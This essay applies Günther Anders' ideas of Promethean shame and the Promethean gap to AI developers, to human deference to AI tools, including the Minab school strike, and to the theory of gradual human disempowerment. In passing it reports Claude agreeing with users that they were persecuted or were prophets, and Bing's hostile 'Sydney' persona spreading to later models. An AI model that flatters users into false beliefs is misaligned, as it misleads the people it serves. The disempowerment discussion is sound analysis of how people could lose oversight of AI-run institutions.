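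The main finding has not held up well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists Maier and colleagues' repeat of the experiment as a failed replication, in which reading about an identified victim explained practically none of the differences between people's responses. Feldman, a co-author of the replication, wrote in a peer review that a 2016 meta-analysis of 22 experiments had found an average correlation of 0.05 between a victim being identified and receiving help, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation fell to 0.002 after Maier and colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also found no difference between appeals that showed one victim and appeals that showed many.

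These failures are evidence against a collapse of compassion, but not against scope insensitivity. Someone who would give the same amount to Rokia as to three million children doesn't favour Rokia, but the amount she gives still doesn't increase with the number of children.

*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 participants, in which a child's picture and story changed people's emotions but did not raise the sums they said they would give. So even if Anders was right that people can feel for one person but not for thousands, it would not follow that they do more for that one person.

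Moche and colleagues also found a simple way to make people more sensitive to numbers. When they asked for money to buy Christmas presents for 20 poor children, participants who first had to say what they would give for one child offered about $90 for all 20, while the others offered about $47. Slovic reports a similar result from Israel, where Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov let people choose between helping one sick child and helping seven others, and 69 per cent chose the seven. People can evidently take numbers into account when the question draws attention to them, without having to feel seven times as much.

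### When compassion is expensive

Slovic and Anders both treat numbness as something that happens to people, but Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne think people partly cause it themselves. In *Escaping Affect* (2011), they argue that people expect the needs of a large group to overwhelm them, so they suppress their emotions before they feel much. In his 2009 thesis, also titled *Escaping Affect*, Cameron contrasts his view with the common one that the collapse of compassion is an "invariant feature" of human emotion.

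If that is right, people should go numb mainly when feeling would require something of them. Cameron and Payne told some students, but not others, that they would later have an opportunity to donate. Only the students who expected the request felt less for eight victims than for one. The others felt more for the eight, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2015). In further experiments, compassion fell only among people who were good at controlling their emotions, and it did not fall among people told to let themselves feel.

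This matters for Anders because a limit of the faculties should not depend on whether somebody is about to ask for money. If students can feel more for eight people than for one when they don't expect such a request, then eight people do not exceed their capacity, and the students who felt less were presumably avoiding something. Cameron told the magazine that compassion may be "a choice, rather than a constraint", in which case people could learn to choose differently.

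The experiments also raise a problem for Anders's claim that people fail to take in whatever they have no say in. Cameron and Payne's students felt most when they didn't expect to be asked for anything. This may be compatible with Anders's claim, since not expecting a request is different from being powerless. But their response suggests another reason why the bookkeeper whose firm makes valves for bombs might not think about the victims: if she did, she might have to give up her job.

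An experiment with eight victims stays within the range Anders allowed, since he thought people could imagine about ten dead. Nobody has shown that students who expect no request would feel more for 200,000 people than for 20,000, and they may well reach a real limit long before either number. Most likely people avoid feelings that would burden them and also have a limited capacity for the feelings they don't avoid, though only the avoidance can change with their incentives.

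### People who describe the catastrophe and continue

In 1956 Anders complained that nobody was afraid. People who build advanced AI are a hard case for him because many of them say they are afraid. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading AI companies that all went on to build much more capable systems.

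Researchers outside those companies share some of the worry. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Over a third put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 per cent or more. AI has advanced a lot since then, so researchers' views may have changed.

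More recent evidence comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios in November. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies told Mills that many employees no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making models do what people intend, had written publicly that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases.

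Mills does not say how many employees hold these views, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, these companies have not overlooked the danger.

### Predicting, picturing, feeling and stopping

People who keep making something dangerous may fail to predict the harm, picture it, or feel anything about it. They may also predict the harm, picture it, and feel something about it, but still continue because they believe their rivals would carry on without them. The Promethean gap covers only the failures to picture and to feel.

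AI developers are worse at prediction than Anders's physicist, who could calculate the blast of a bomb. The researchers in Grace's survey could only give rough odds, and they disagreed widely. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic shocked people who work on such systems. This uncertainty gives developers a reason to continue that the makers of a hydrogen bomb did not have. Someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of disaster and a good chance of curing many diseases may be making a terrible bet by continuing, but his imagination may not have failed.

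There is hardly any evidence about what people can picture. Slovic retells a story from the writer Annie Dillard, who told her seven-year-old daughter that it was hard to imagine 138,000 people drowning, as had happened in Bangladesh in 1991. The girl said it was easy: "Lots and lots of dots in blue water." She had pictured the right event but left out the people. Anders would say that adults do the same, and he may be right, but the experiments with birds and donations did not ask participants what they pictured. The many detailed accounts AI researchers have written of how a catastrophe might unfold do not settle the question either, since an account can describe the machines closely and include almost nothing about the victims as people.

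The evidence about feeling is better but mixed. People's offers of money rise much too slowly with the number of victims, while their feelings seem to depend partly on what they stand to lose by having them. On Cameron and Payne's account, someone who works for an AI company should be especially good at not feeling the danger, because taking it to heart could mean losing a salary, often shares, and work that he may love. Yet the people who spoke to Mills did express fear. They spoke anonymously, which is a smaller sacrifice than resigning. They also did not need to extend their feeling for one victim to many, because human extinction would include themselves and their children.

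The evidence is strongest for the failure to stop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. A company would want limits that bind everyone if it feared that stopping alone would only mean losing its position to a competitor. Employees told Mills that they expected executives to choose profit over safety. Like the owner of the valve firm, these executives could have an excellent moral imagination and still yield to competitive pressure. But "the others will not stop" is also a convenient belief for someone who does not want to stop, and none of the companies has yet had to show what it would do if the others stopped.

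### Knowing and grasping

Anders would not have been impressed by the warnings, because he thought people could know about a danger without grasping it. Signing a statement about extinction takes about a minute. He would have asked what the signatories did the next morning, when most of them went to work.

This reply has some force, because a longtime smoker can state the risk accurately and be untouched by it. But if Anders counts going to work as proof that someone has not grasped the danger, then by his definition only people who resign can grasp it. An engineer may stay because she believes a less careful person would take her place. She may be wrong about that and still lie awake every night over the danger. Anders needs another sign of grasping, such as what she does when her rivals stop. If she has grasped the danger and only competition keeps her at work, she should stop too.

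Something similar happened to the makers of the first atomic bomb. Many of them had joined the project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany would not, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else stayed. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled the reasons they gave him. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared that leaving would damage their careers.

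The work went on after the rival dropped out, so rivalry was not all that had kept it going. The curious physicists come closest to Anders's description, because they could look forward to the explosion as a test of their calculations. But the ones who feared for their careers understood enough to know that they ought to leave.

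## Does shame explain deference to AI?

Rotblat's colleagues decided for themselves whether to go on building the bomb, but Anders feared that people would leave such decisions to computers. In his essay on Promethean shame, he describes a case in which he thought they already had. Many people now follow the advice of AI systems, sometimes when it is wrong. Even if machines make people ashamed, shame may not be why people defer to them, since someone can feel small beside a machine and still ignore its advice.

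### The general and the electric brain

Anders's case comes from the Korean War, when General Douglas MacArthur, commander of the United Nations forces, proposed measures that might have started a third world war. In Anders's account, MacArthur's superiors took the decision away from him but did not make it themselves. They gave the data to an "electric brain" and accepted its answer, which went against the general. Maschewski and Nosthoff (2018), in *„Passivität im Kostüm der Aktivität“*, note that Anders was struck by the English expression "to feed" a computer.

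Anders objected that the computer worked only with figures, so dead people and ruined countries had to enter the calculation as profit and loss. In the essay on the bomb, he calls computers "oracle machines" that people build so that they can pass responsibility to them. In his account, the person stands by while the machine runs, half grateful and half triumphant to be rid of the responsibility. Deciding what one ought to do becomes merely a matter of finding the correct move, as in chess.

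The story is probably wrong, at least about why MacArthur was defeated. President Truman, fearing a wider war, refused to let him bomb China. On 24 March 1951, according to the Seventh Air Force, MacArthur sent China an ultimatum without consulting his superiors. Two weeks later, Truman called in his advisers George Marshall, Omar Bradley, Dean Acheson and Averell Harriman, according to WW2DB's *6 Apr 1951*. Truman then dismissed MacArthur from all four of his posts, as Simpson (1966) recounts in *The Decision to Dismiss General MacArthur*.

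The usual histories don't mention a computer playing any part in these events. Computers were still rare, and *Man and Machine in the 1960s* counts only seven general-purpose digital machines in all of American manufacturing in 1951. The armed forces had a few for planning supplies, so somebody may have run figures on the war and a newspaper may have exaggerated their importance. But Truman had his own reasons for his decision and four people to discuss them with. In 1952 MacArthur became chairman of Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer. Anders might have called this desertion to the side of the machines, but it would be an odd choice for a man whom a computer had publicly humiliated.

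Anders's warning about relying on numbers does not depend on the story. Anyone who lets a calculation settle a question of war leaves out whatever cannot be counted, and can then blame the calculation. Without the story, however, Anders loses his one public example of people handing over such a decision.

Even if the MacArthur story were true, it would not connect shame with deference. MacArthur was humiliated, but he was hardly deferential. The people who deferred were, by Anders's own description of such people, grateful and triumphant. Anders could reply that they no longer felt humiliated because they had already adopted the machine's standards. But people are also relieved to pass a hard decision to a committee, and nobody thinks shame explains that relief.

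### Schwarz on war and moral atrophy

The political theorist Elke Schwarz has done the most to apply Anders to military AI. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, she writes that our dependence on digital technology comes from "a sense of both inferiority and convenience". People who feel inferior to machines look to them for authority and absolution. Because they leave more decisions to machines, they get less practice making decisions and eventually become worse at judging whether a machine's answer is acceptable. Schwarz calls this "moral atrophy" in the subtitle of *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019).

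In Schwarz's account, an officer using a targeting system has little time and sees the war through a screen designed to prompt action. Schwarz draws on the engineer Missy Cummings's research on "automation bias", the tendency to ignore contrary information, or not look for it, once a computer has offered a solution.

One of Schwarz's examples is the "ethical governor", software that Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam proposed for armed robots. It checks a planned attack against the laws of war and shows the operator whether permission to fire is granted or denied. If it is denied, two operators together can override the software with a key. Schwarz objects that the governor only applies the rules coded into it. It would not detect that the robot had mistaken a man laying down his weapon for a legitimate target. The operator, who knows little about what is happening on the ground, will probably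 trust it and then take the blame. Schwarz calls this position the "moral crumple zone", a term from Madeleine Elish.

The argument about practice is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured whether officers' moral judgment declines as they use such systems. But it does not depend on shame, since an officer who thinks computers are stupid will also get out of practice if his superiors make him use one for every decision. Schwarz's other causes (convenience, haste, the design of the screen) would produce the same deference in someone who had never felt inferior to a machine. In her essay for Political Theology Network, she writes that people join the world of AI "at first reluctantly, then for convenience, then enthusiastically". This sequence is believable, but it does not sound much like shame.

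### Babich on resentment

In Political Theology, Babette Babich writes that people go blank in front of AI, or even a spell checker, and defer "almost automatically" because they assume it is quicker and makes fewer mistakes than they do. In 2024 she described Promethean shame as technological *ressentiment*, Nietzsche's word for the grudge that people who feel weak bear against the strong. She thinks this can help with questions of surveillance and AI ethics, because Anders saw that people adapt themselves to their technology rather than the other way round. Manipulating the population of Nazi Germany took mass meetings and mass psychology. Babich argues that people today manipulate themselves, at home and in their own time, using devices and subscriptions they pay for, and so supply the means for others to watch them.

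This is a good description of surveillance that nobody has to impose by force, but resentment is a strange explanation for it. People who resent a rival do not usually ask for his advice, and we might expect them to enjoy his mistakes. A man who lets an insurer track his driving may simply want the discount. Babich herself gives a simpler reason for deference when she adds that the machine's way is "certainly: easier". If using a spell checker is easier and more accurate than checking the spelling himself, a writer has two reasons to accept its corrections that do not involve shame.

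### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

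Bloomberg's account relies on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The fullest summary is *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. It lists outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Retired general David Petraeus says he believes a human made the final decision.

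Nobody outside the Pentagon's review of the Iran school strike can say how much weight the officers gave to Maven's recommendation, because the findings are still secret. Investigators began interviewing service members in March, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress pressed for the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

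"Over-reliance" also describes what the officers did but doesn't explain why. According to Newsweek, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If a proper check took an analyst two hours, 1,000 targets would need more than 80 analysts working around the clock. Whoever set that pace and cut the staff largely decided how much checking there would be, whatever the officers thought of themselves. An analyst who relied on the same outdated intelligence might also have chosen the same building without AI.

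Shame would be relevant if an officer doubted the target and had time to say so, but kept quiet because he thought the system must know better. Newsweek mentions ignored warnings, so the findings could include such a case. Until they appear, Minab is evidence of the harm that hurried reliance on a machine may do, but not that any feeling led to that reliance.

### Good reasons to follow a machine

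Suppose the bookkeeper gets 900 columns in 1,000 right, the computing machine gets 980 right, and their mistakes are independent. On average, only the machine will be right in 98 columns, and only she will be right in 18. If their totals differ and she has no time to check, she should accept the machine's, as she would accept the total of a colleague with the same record. She will then accept 18 wrong totals where her own was right. An observer who saw only those 18 columns might conclude that the machine had intimidated her, though she was following the best rule available.

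Her trust is reasonable only where the machine's record applies. A machine that adds well may be useless for spotting forged invoices, and its record from last year may not hold for this year's accounts. She should also check more carefully when a mistake would do more harm. So even if deferring to a machine is rational in general, it could still have been careless at Minab.

Military officers may also have moral reasons to use AI. An AI system may be more precise than a human process but less proven. Filler points out in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that an officer who picks the human process for its predictability may kill civilians whom the system would have spared. Filler does not think this relieves anyone of responsibility. The navy dismisses a captain whose ship collides with another through negligence while she is asleep in her cabin, and he thinks the same rule should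 apply to a commander whose AI system makes a mistake.

Filler explains excessive deference by pressure and by what institutions allow. American commanders fear that China will decide faster than they can, so they come to see speed as necessary for survival. AI also gives leaders what he calls a "moral car wash". When enough confidence scores and approval steps separate them from a killing, they can experience it as something the procedure authorised rather than something they did.

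This is closer to Anders's picture of the man washing his hands than to Promethean shame, because a leader who uses a computer to avoid blame may have a very high opinion of himself. He also doesn't need a computer to avoid blame. The Texas jurors who thought Eatherly seemed sane still sent him to the hospital because they assumed the doctors must know, and office workers have always found it safer to follow the approved method, even when it turns out to be wrong.

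### People who call a chatbot "Master"

The best figures on how often people treat AI as an authority come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Both lead researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI models read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and a stronger model rated the rest on four-level scales. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's, a fairly loose standard with only four levels.

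One scale measured "authority projection". At the mild level, a user might tell Claude that it is the expert on some subject. At the moderate level, he regularly puts its judgment above his own, with remarks like "you know better than me". At the severe level, he submits to it completely. Severe cases occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Severe distress or vulnerability was much more common, appearing in about one in 300. For a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day, the size Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, the rate for authority projection would mean at least 10,000 severe cases a day.

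Some of these users called Claude "Master", "owner" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. They come closer to the humiliated human being Anders described than anyone in the experiments on confidence does. But these are titles for people, and the users seem to want a person who will give them orders, which is different from T.'s wish to be less like a person. Some of the conversations may also have been games.

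Flattery also seems to matter more than humiliation. When Claude risked giving someone a false picture of reality, it most often did so by agreeing too eagerly. It agreed with some users that they were victims of organised persecution, and with others that they were prophets. Someone who believes a chatbot because it calls him a prophet is not deferring to it out of a low opinion of himself.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of such risks in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1 per cent of those about software. These figures do not measure where people defer most, because the study was designed to find distorted beliefs and delegated personal decisions. A programmer who lets Claude write an entire program has deferred a great deal but would not normally be counted, and Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not always harmful. The figures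 are therefore not evidence that people defer most where the machine's superiority is least established, which would be a reason to doubt that deference is rational trust.

The researchers found signs in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018 per cent) that a user had acted against their own values on Claude's advice or with its words. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their own intuition. By then, they thought their own judgment was better than the machine's. But users also tended to rate the riskier conversations higher. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a robust human desire to defer, though any such desire is probably much older than computers.

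### Cognitive surrender

Conversations with AI show people deferring to it but seldom show whether its advice was right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave controlled whether the advice was right. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

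Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. In their first experiment, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender in this way, as were people who enjoy thinking less.

The participants' trust was understandable at first, since chatbots usually get such questions right and nobody had warned them about this one. But in one experiment they earned money for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They then overruled the faulty assistant more often, though it still led many of them into mistakes. This suggests that some participants had deferred to save effort, which they were willing to make when they were paid for right answers. The rest of the deference came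 from trusting the assistant more than its accuracy justified.

Using the assistant also made people more confident in their answers, even though many of its answers were wrong. If they had deferred out of shame, they should have thought less of themselves afterwards. Instead, they seem to have mistaken the machine's ability for their own, as people who work with AI often do.

### Following wrong advice and ignoring good advice

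Experienced professionals defer too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a rating they believed came from an AI. When that rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent.

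This pattern fits both explanations, because inexperienced radiologists have more reason to trust a machine over themselves and are also more likely to feel inferior to it. Still, 20 per cent is so low that many of them must have given up a judgment they would have got right alone.

Other radiologists make the opposite mistake. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists the predictions of an AI that was more accurate than most of them. On average their diagnoses did not improve, partly because they gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading of the images. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) used the term "algorithm aversion" for a similar pattern among people choosing between a statistical forecast and a human one. Those who had seen the statistical model make mistakes tended to avoid it, even if they had also seen it do better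 than the human forecaster.

Algorithm aversion is a problem for the view that people follow a machine's advice exactly as far as it is accurate. It is a bigger problem for Anders, because people in studies of it had seen a machine outperform a human, sometimes themselves, and still sided with the human. Anders could say they were taking revenge, but then shame would explain refusing a machine's advice as easily as accepting it.

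Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied a task closer to war, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. People also considered whether the adviser was described as highly competent or still in testing, as people who care about accuracy would.

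### Losing to the machine and then ignoring it

If shame causes deference, people should defer more the more inferior they feel to the machine, even on a task they know they do better. They should still defer when they have plenty of time, money at stake and nobody to blame them. If they defer out of rational trust, their deference should depend on the machine's record on the task at hand, and they should stop deferring once they know their own record is better. People who defer for convenience will start checking the machine's answers when checking is easy or well paid, and people who defer to avoid blame will stop deferring when nobody will hold them responsible.

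Most of the evidence fits a mixture of trust and convenience. People respond to a machine's reputation, and some respond to payment. But they judge its accuracy badly, trusting it too much when it is fluent and too little after seeing it fail.

The result most favourable to Anders comes from chess puzzles. In a study by Leah Chong and colleagues (2022), people's decisions to accept or reject an AI's suggested moves depended on their confidence in themselves rather than their confidence in the AI. People often blamed themselves when the AI performed badly, and so kept relying on it. This looks like deference based on feeling inferior rather than on the AI's accuracy. But players can doubt their ability at chess without being ashamed of it, and shame and low confidence did not go together in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

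Nobody seems to have varied how inferior people feel while keeping the machine's known accuracy the same. In such an experiment, the bookkeeper and others like her could first add columns of figures. Some would lose badly to the machine, some would lose by the same margin to a person, and the rest would have no rival. All of them would then look for forged invoices with the machine's advice. Before they started, a long practice round would show each of them that she finds 75 forgeries in 100 and the machine only 55. Each would work alone with plenty of time and earn money for each correct answer.

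If people defer to machines out of rational trust, losing to the machine at addition should not affect whether participants follow its advice about forgeries, because they know it is worse at finding them. Anders would have the evidence he lacked if those who had lost followed the machine's bad advice more than the others did, and those who reported the most shame followed it most. The researchers would have to ask about shame and confidence separately, because deference caused by a loss of confidence would not support his explanation.

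The researchers could add a question whose answers can't be scored, such as whether the firm should keep selling valves to the bomb makers. The machine's skill at addition is no reason to accept its answer. If the bookkeepers who had lost to the machine were more willing to let it decide, the researchers would still need to find out whether those bookkeepers felt unfit to decide for themselves or had only assumed that a machine so good at arithmetic must also have good judgment.

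## What Anders adds to the theory of gradual disempowerment

A bookkeeper who lets a machine decide whether to sell valves to bomb makers gives up one decision. Some AI researchers worry that humanity could give up nearly all of its decisions, a few at a time, without any machine seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses incentives almost exclusively to explain how this could happen. Anders described a similar outcome in volume two, but he was more interested in why people would go along with it.

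### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues note that markets, governments and cultures now give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. It is also because institutions can't run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what they want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so they have reason to educate people and avoid enraging them. Even a dictator depends on police, who might refuse an order to shoot.

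AI could remove the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that machines could not do. A person using a calculator still has to know what to calculate, but AI increasingly decides that too. A firm that keeps people in charge becomes slower and more expensive than its rivals, so competition pushes it to hand over more decisions to AI. Expectations speed this up, because employers who think AI will soon do a job stop training people for it and then have to rely on AI.

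Once institutions need people less, they can drift away from what people want. As wages shrink, households have less to spend, so producers have less reason to please them. Governments that live on oil revenue are often less answerable to their citizens than those that depend on taxing them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state that lives on taxes from AI companies. Such a state would also have automated police, who would not refuse orders as human police can.

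Culture could drift too. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but now AI systems can also spread ideas. A small example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and these became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' models then took on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

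Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not correct one another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, people who used to fund the state would live on its payments, and would depend on its goodwill just when it needed them less. Meanwhile, the companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

In the milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", people might be richer than ever but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, which could end in extinction. Nobody has to intend either outcome, since every manager, official and AI system may just be doing their job.

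### A world without us

In his 1979 preface to volume two, Anders wrote that technology had become the "subject of history", the role that earlier thinkers had given to nations or classes. Humans were now merely "co-historical", present while technology made history. He thought that politics now took place within a situation created by the atom bomb, whereas people said that the bomb existed within their political situation.

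Anders says that we have "abdicated", or let others depose us. This happened extremely fast by the standards of world history, but too gradually for anyone to notice within a lifetime. He thought science fiction writers and comic strip artists had recognised it decades before philosophers did, and had made money from it.

Some of his evidence for the abdication is poor. He took the neutron bomb, designed to kill people while doing less damage to buildings, as proof that we rank our products above ourselves. But its supporters also wanted a weapon that could stop Soviet tanks without flattening the West German towns around them.

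Anders is more convincing about factories. He argues that any machine works better if its suppliers, power supply and customers work as precisely as it does, so machines tend to merge into ever larger ones. He imagines the final, total machine telling its parts, which include people, that it needs them all but in an emergency "can do without any one of you". In 1978 he read that the Japanese company Kawasaki was boasting of an unmanned factory, and he proposed a "workers quotient", the number of people who must work to provide for a hundred. He expected it to fall towards zero in rich countries, although he thought managers only wanted to keep their firms running and did not aim at unemployment.

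In the motto of volume two, Anders warns that the world changes even without our help, and that we must interpret the change so that it does not end in "a world without us". This could mean a world where everyone is dead or one that no longer needs the living. Kulveit and colleagues allow for both in their 2025 argument, but they go further than Anders by claiming that AI systems can also take over much of the buying. His machines still need people as customers, and he never properly explains how people without wages would pay.

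### Why people might not resist

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would "not necessarily" notice what was happening and join together to stop it, because the institutions they would use to resist are under the same pressures as other institutions, and some of the harms may be hard to recognise in advance.

Anders suggests other reasons. People who measure themselves by machines may think it right that machines decide, and people who are glad to be rid of a responsibility will not ask for it back. They may also be unable to picture what they are losing. Anders developed the idea of the Promethean gap mainly for the bomb, which could destroy everything in a day, but his remark about the abdication extends the idea to slow losses, whose total is too large to imagine even though each step is too small to notice.

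Volume two also describes isolation. A worker in an automated plant, like the man Anders met in Marl, sits alone and has no workmates to organise with. After work he watches television with millions of others who are equally alone. Anders calls these viewers "mass hermits". They receive their opinions as finished goods and mistake them for their own. A secret report from Molussia, his imaginary country, advises rulers to show that they smoke the same cigarettes as everyone else, so that people will trust them and let them make decisions without interference.

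Shame has largely disappeared from this account. According to Anders, workers in automated plants no longer feel Promethean shame, because nobody compares himself with a machine complex that replaces 50,000 workers. If he is right, shame should fade as machines improve, just when Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose the most influence. His ideas about relief, isolation and the limits of imagination would then be more useful to the theory of disempowerment than his idea of shame.

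Anders sometimes expected people to resist. He predicted that mass unemployment would bring panic and attacks on automated factories. In Molussia the unemployed occupy the factories and demand to work. The executives have many of them killed, but the revolts continue and the society collapses. These people notice that they have lost their work, but they fight to get their old tasks back rather than for a say in how the factories are run.

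### A benefits office

Suppose a city employs 200 caseworkers to decide who receives disability payments. In the first year, an AI system drafts the decisions and the caseworkers correct them. The drafts are good and the backlog disappears. By the third year, each caseworker approves 150 drafts a day. In the fifth year, the city keeps only 20 people, to hear appeals. By the eighth year, claimants' own AI systems are writing more appeals than 20 people can read, so the city automates the appeals process too.

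According to the incentive account, every step saves money or time, and a mayor who refused would have to defend longer waits. The decisions may even be fairer. But a caseworker who thought a rule was cruel could have bent it, complained to a councillor or gone to a newspaper. Now a mayor who wants to cut payments only has to change an instruction, and nobody in the office will object. This can happen even if the AI system follows every instruction. If the city now gets most of its revenue from taxes on automated businesses, it also has less reason to care whether the claimants are satisfied.

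Anders would want to know what the caseworkers were thinking in the third year. One believes the system is more consistent than she could ever be, and is embarrassed by her old mistakes. Another used to lie awake over the people he had refused, and is relieved that he no longer makes those decisions. When their union proposes a strike to keep people in charge, neither thinks there is much to defend except their wages. The councillors approve each step separately and never vote on whether people should stop deciding who gets help. If they try to picture the result, they probably imagine empty desks rather than a claimant who can't find anyone to persuade.

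Most of this would have happened whatever anyone felt. A caseworker with 150 drafts a day has about three minutes for each, so she will approve nearly all of them even if she thinks the system is stupid. Anders's account helps explain only cases where somebody could easily have refused, for instance if the council had money to spare in the eighth year and automated the appeals anyway.

People do sometimes refuse. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated system, much cruder than AI, to estimate benefit recipients' incomes from yearly averages. The government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. Recipients, journalists and lawyers fought the scheme for years, until the government abandoned it and repaid the money. But the bills made the harm easy to notice, and a gentler system that made fewer mistakes might have met less resistance. Kulveit and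 colleagues could also point out that the victims needed human journalists and judges to win.

### If every AI does what its user wants

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that gradual disempowerment is plausible if AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend and cost no more than systems that don't. Citizens and shareholders would then have excellent advisers. For example, a councillor could ask an AI system what the city would lose by automating appeals and get an honest answer while she still had a vote.

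Kulveit and colleagues reply that institutions can drift even while each AI system successfully follows its own goals. The mayor's and the claimant's systems each serve their own user, but neither has the task of preserving self-government. An honest adviser might tell a firm's owner that automation will leave everyone with less influence, and add, correctly, that she will go bankrupt if she alone doesn't automate. Owning property may not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

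This reply is good on competition but weaker on ignorance. People with honest advisers would at least know what was happening, and limits are easier to agree on when everyone knows. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that would speak for people's interests. Reliable AI would therefore make people much less likely to lose control without noticing, though they might still lose it because they could not make a binding agreement.

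An AI system that does what its user wants will also make decisions for him if he wants it to. The relieved caseworker would ask for this, and a perfectly obedient system would do it.

### Technology as fate

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises theories of gradual disempowerment for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He says the theories include only the feedback that speeds the process up, and leave out conflict and how people interpret what is happening to them. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička thinks fear or hope about advanced AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank.

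This is not entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, protests and regulation and think people can still intervene. But they treat these mostly as forces AI will weaken. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, which is the kind of opposition Jedlička has in mind. Yet the studios gave in because they needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear.

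Anders is much more open to the charge of determinism. In volume two he calls the age of technocracy "definitive and irrevocable" and says that the machines' struggle to merge into one "can no longer fail". Political Theology's *Promethean Speculations* reads his history of technology as a story of human beings falling back into an archaic powerlessness at the height of their power. Political Theology Network denies that he was a determinist, because he criticised people for complying as much as he criticised technology. That defence is reasonable, since criticising people for complying assumes that they could have refused.

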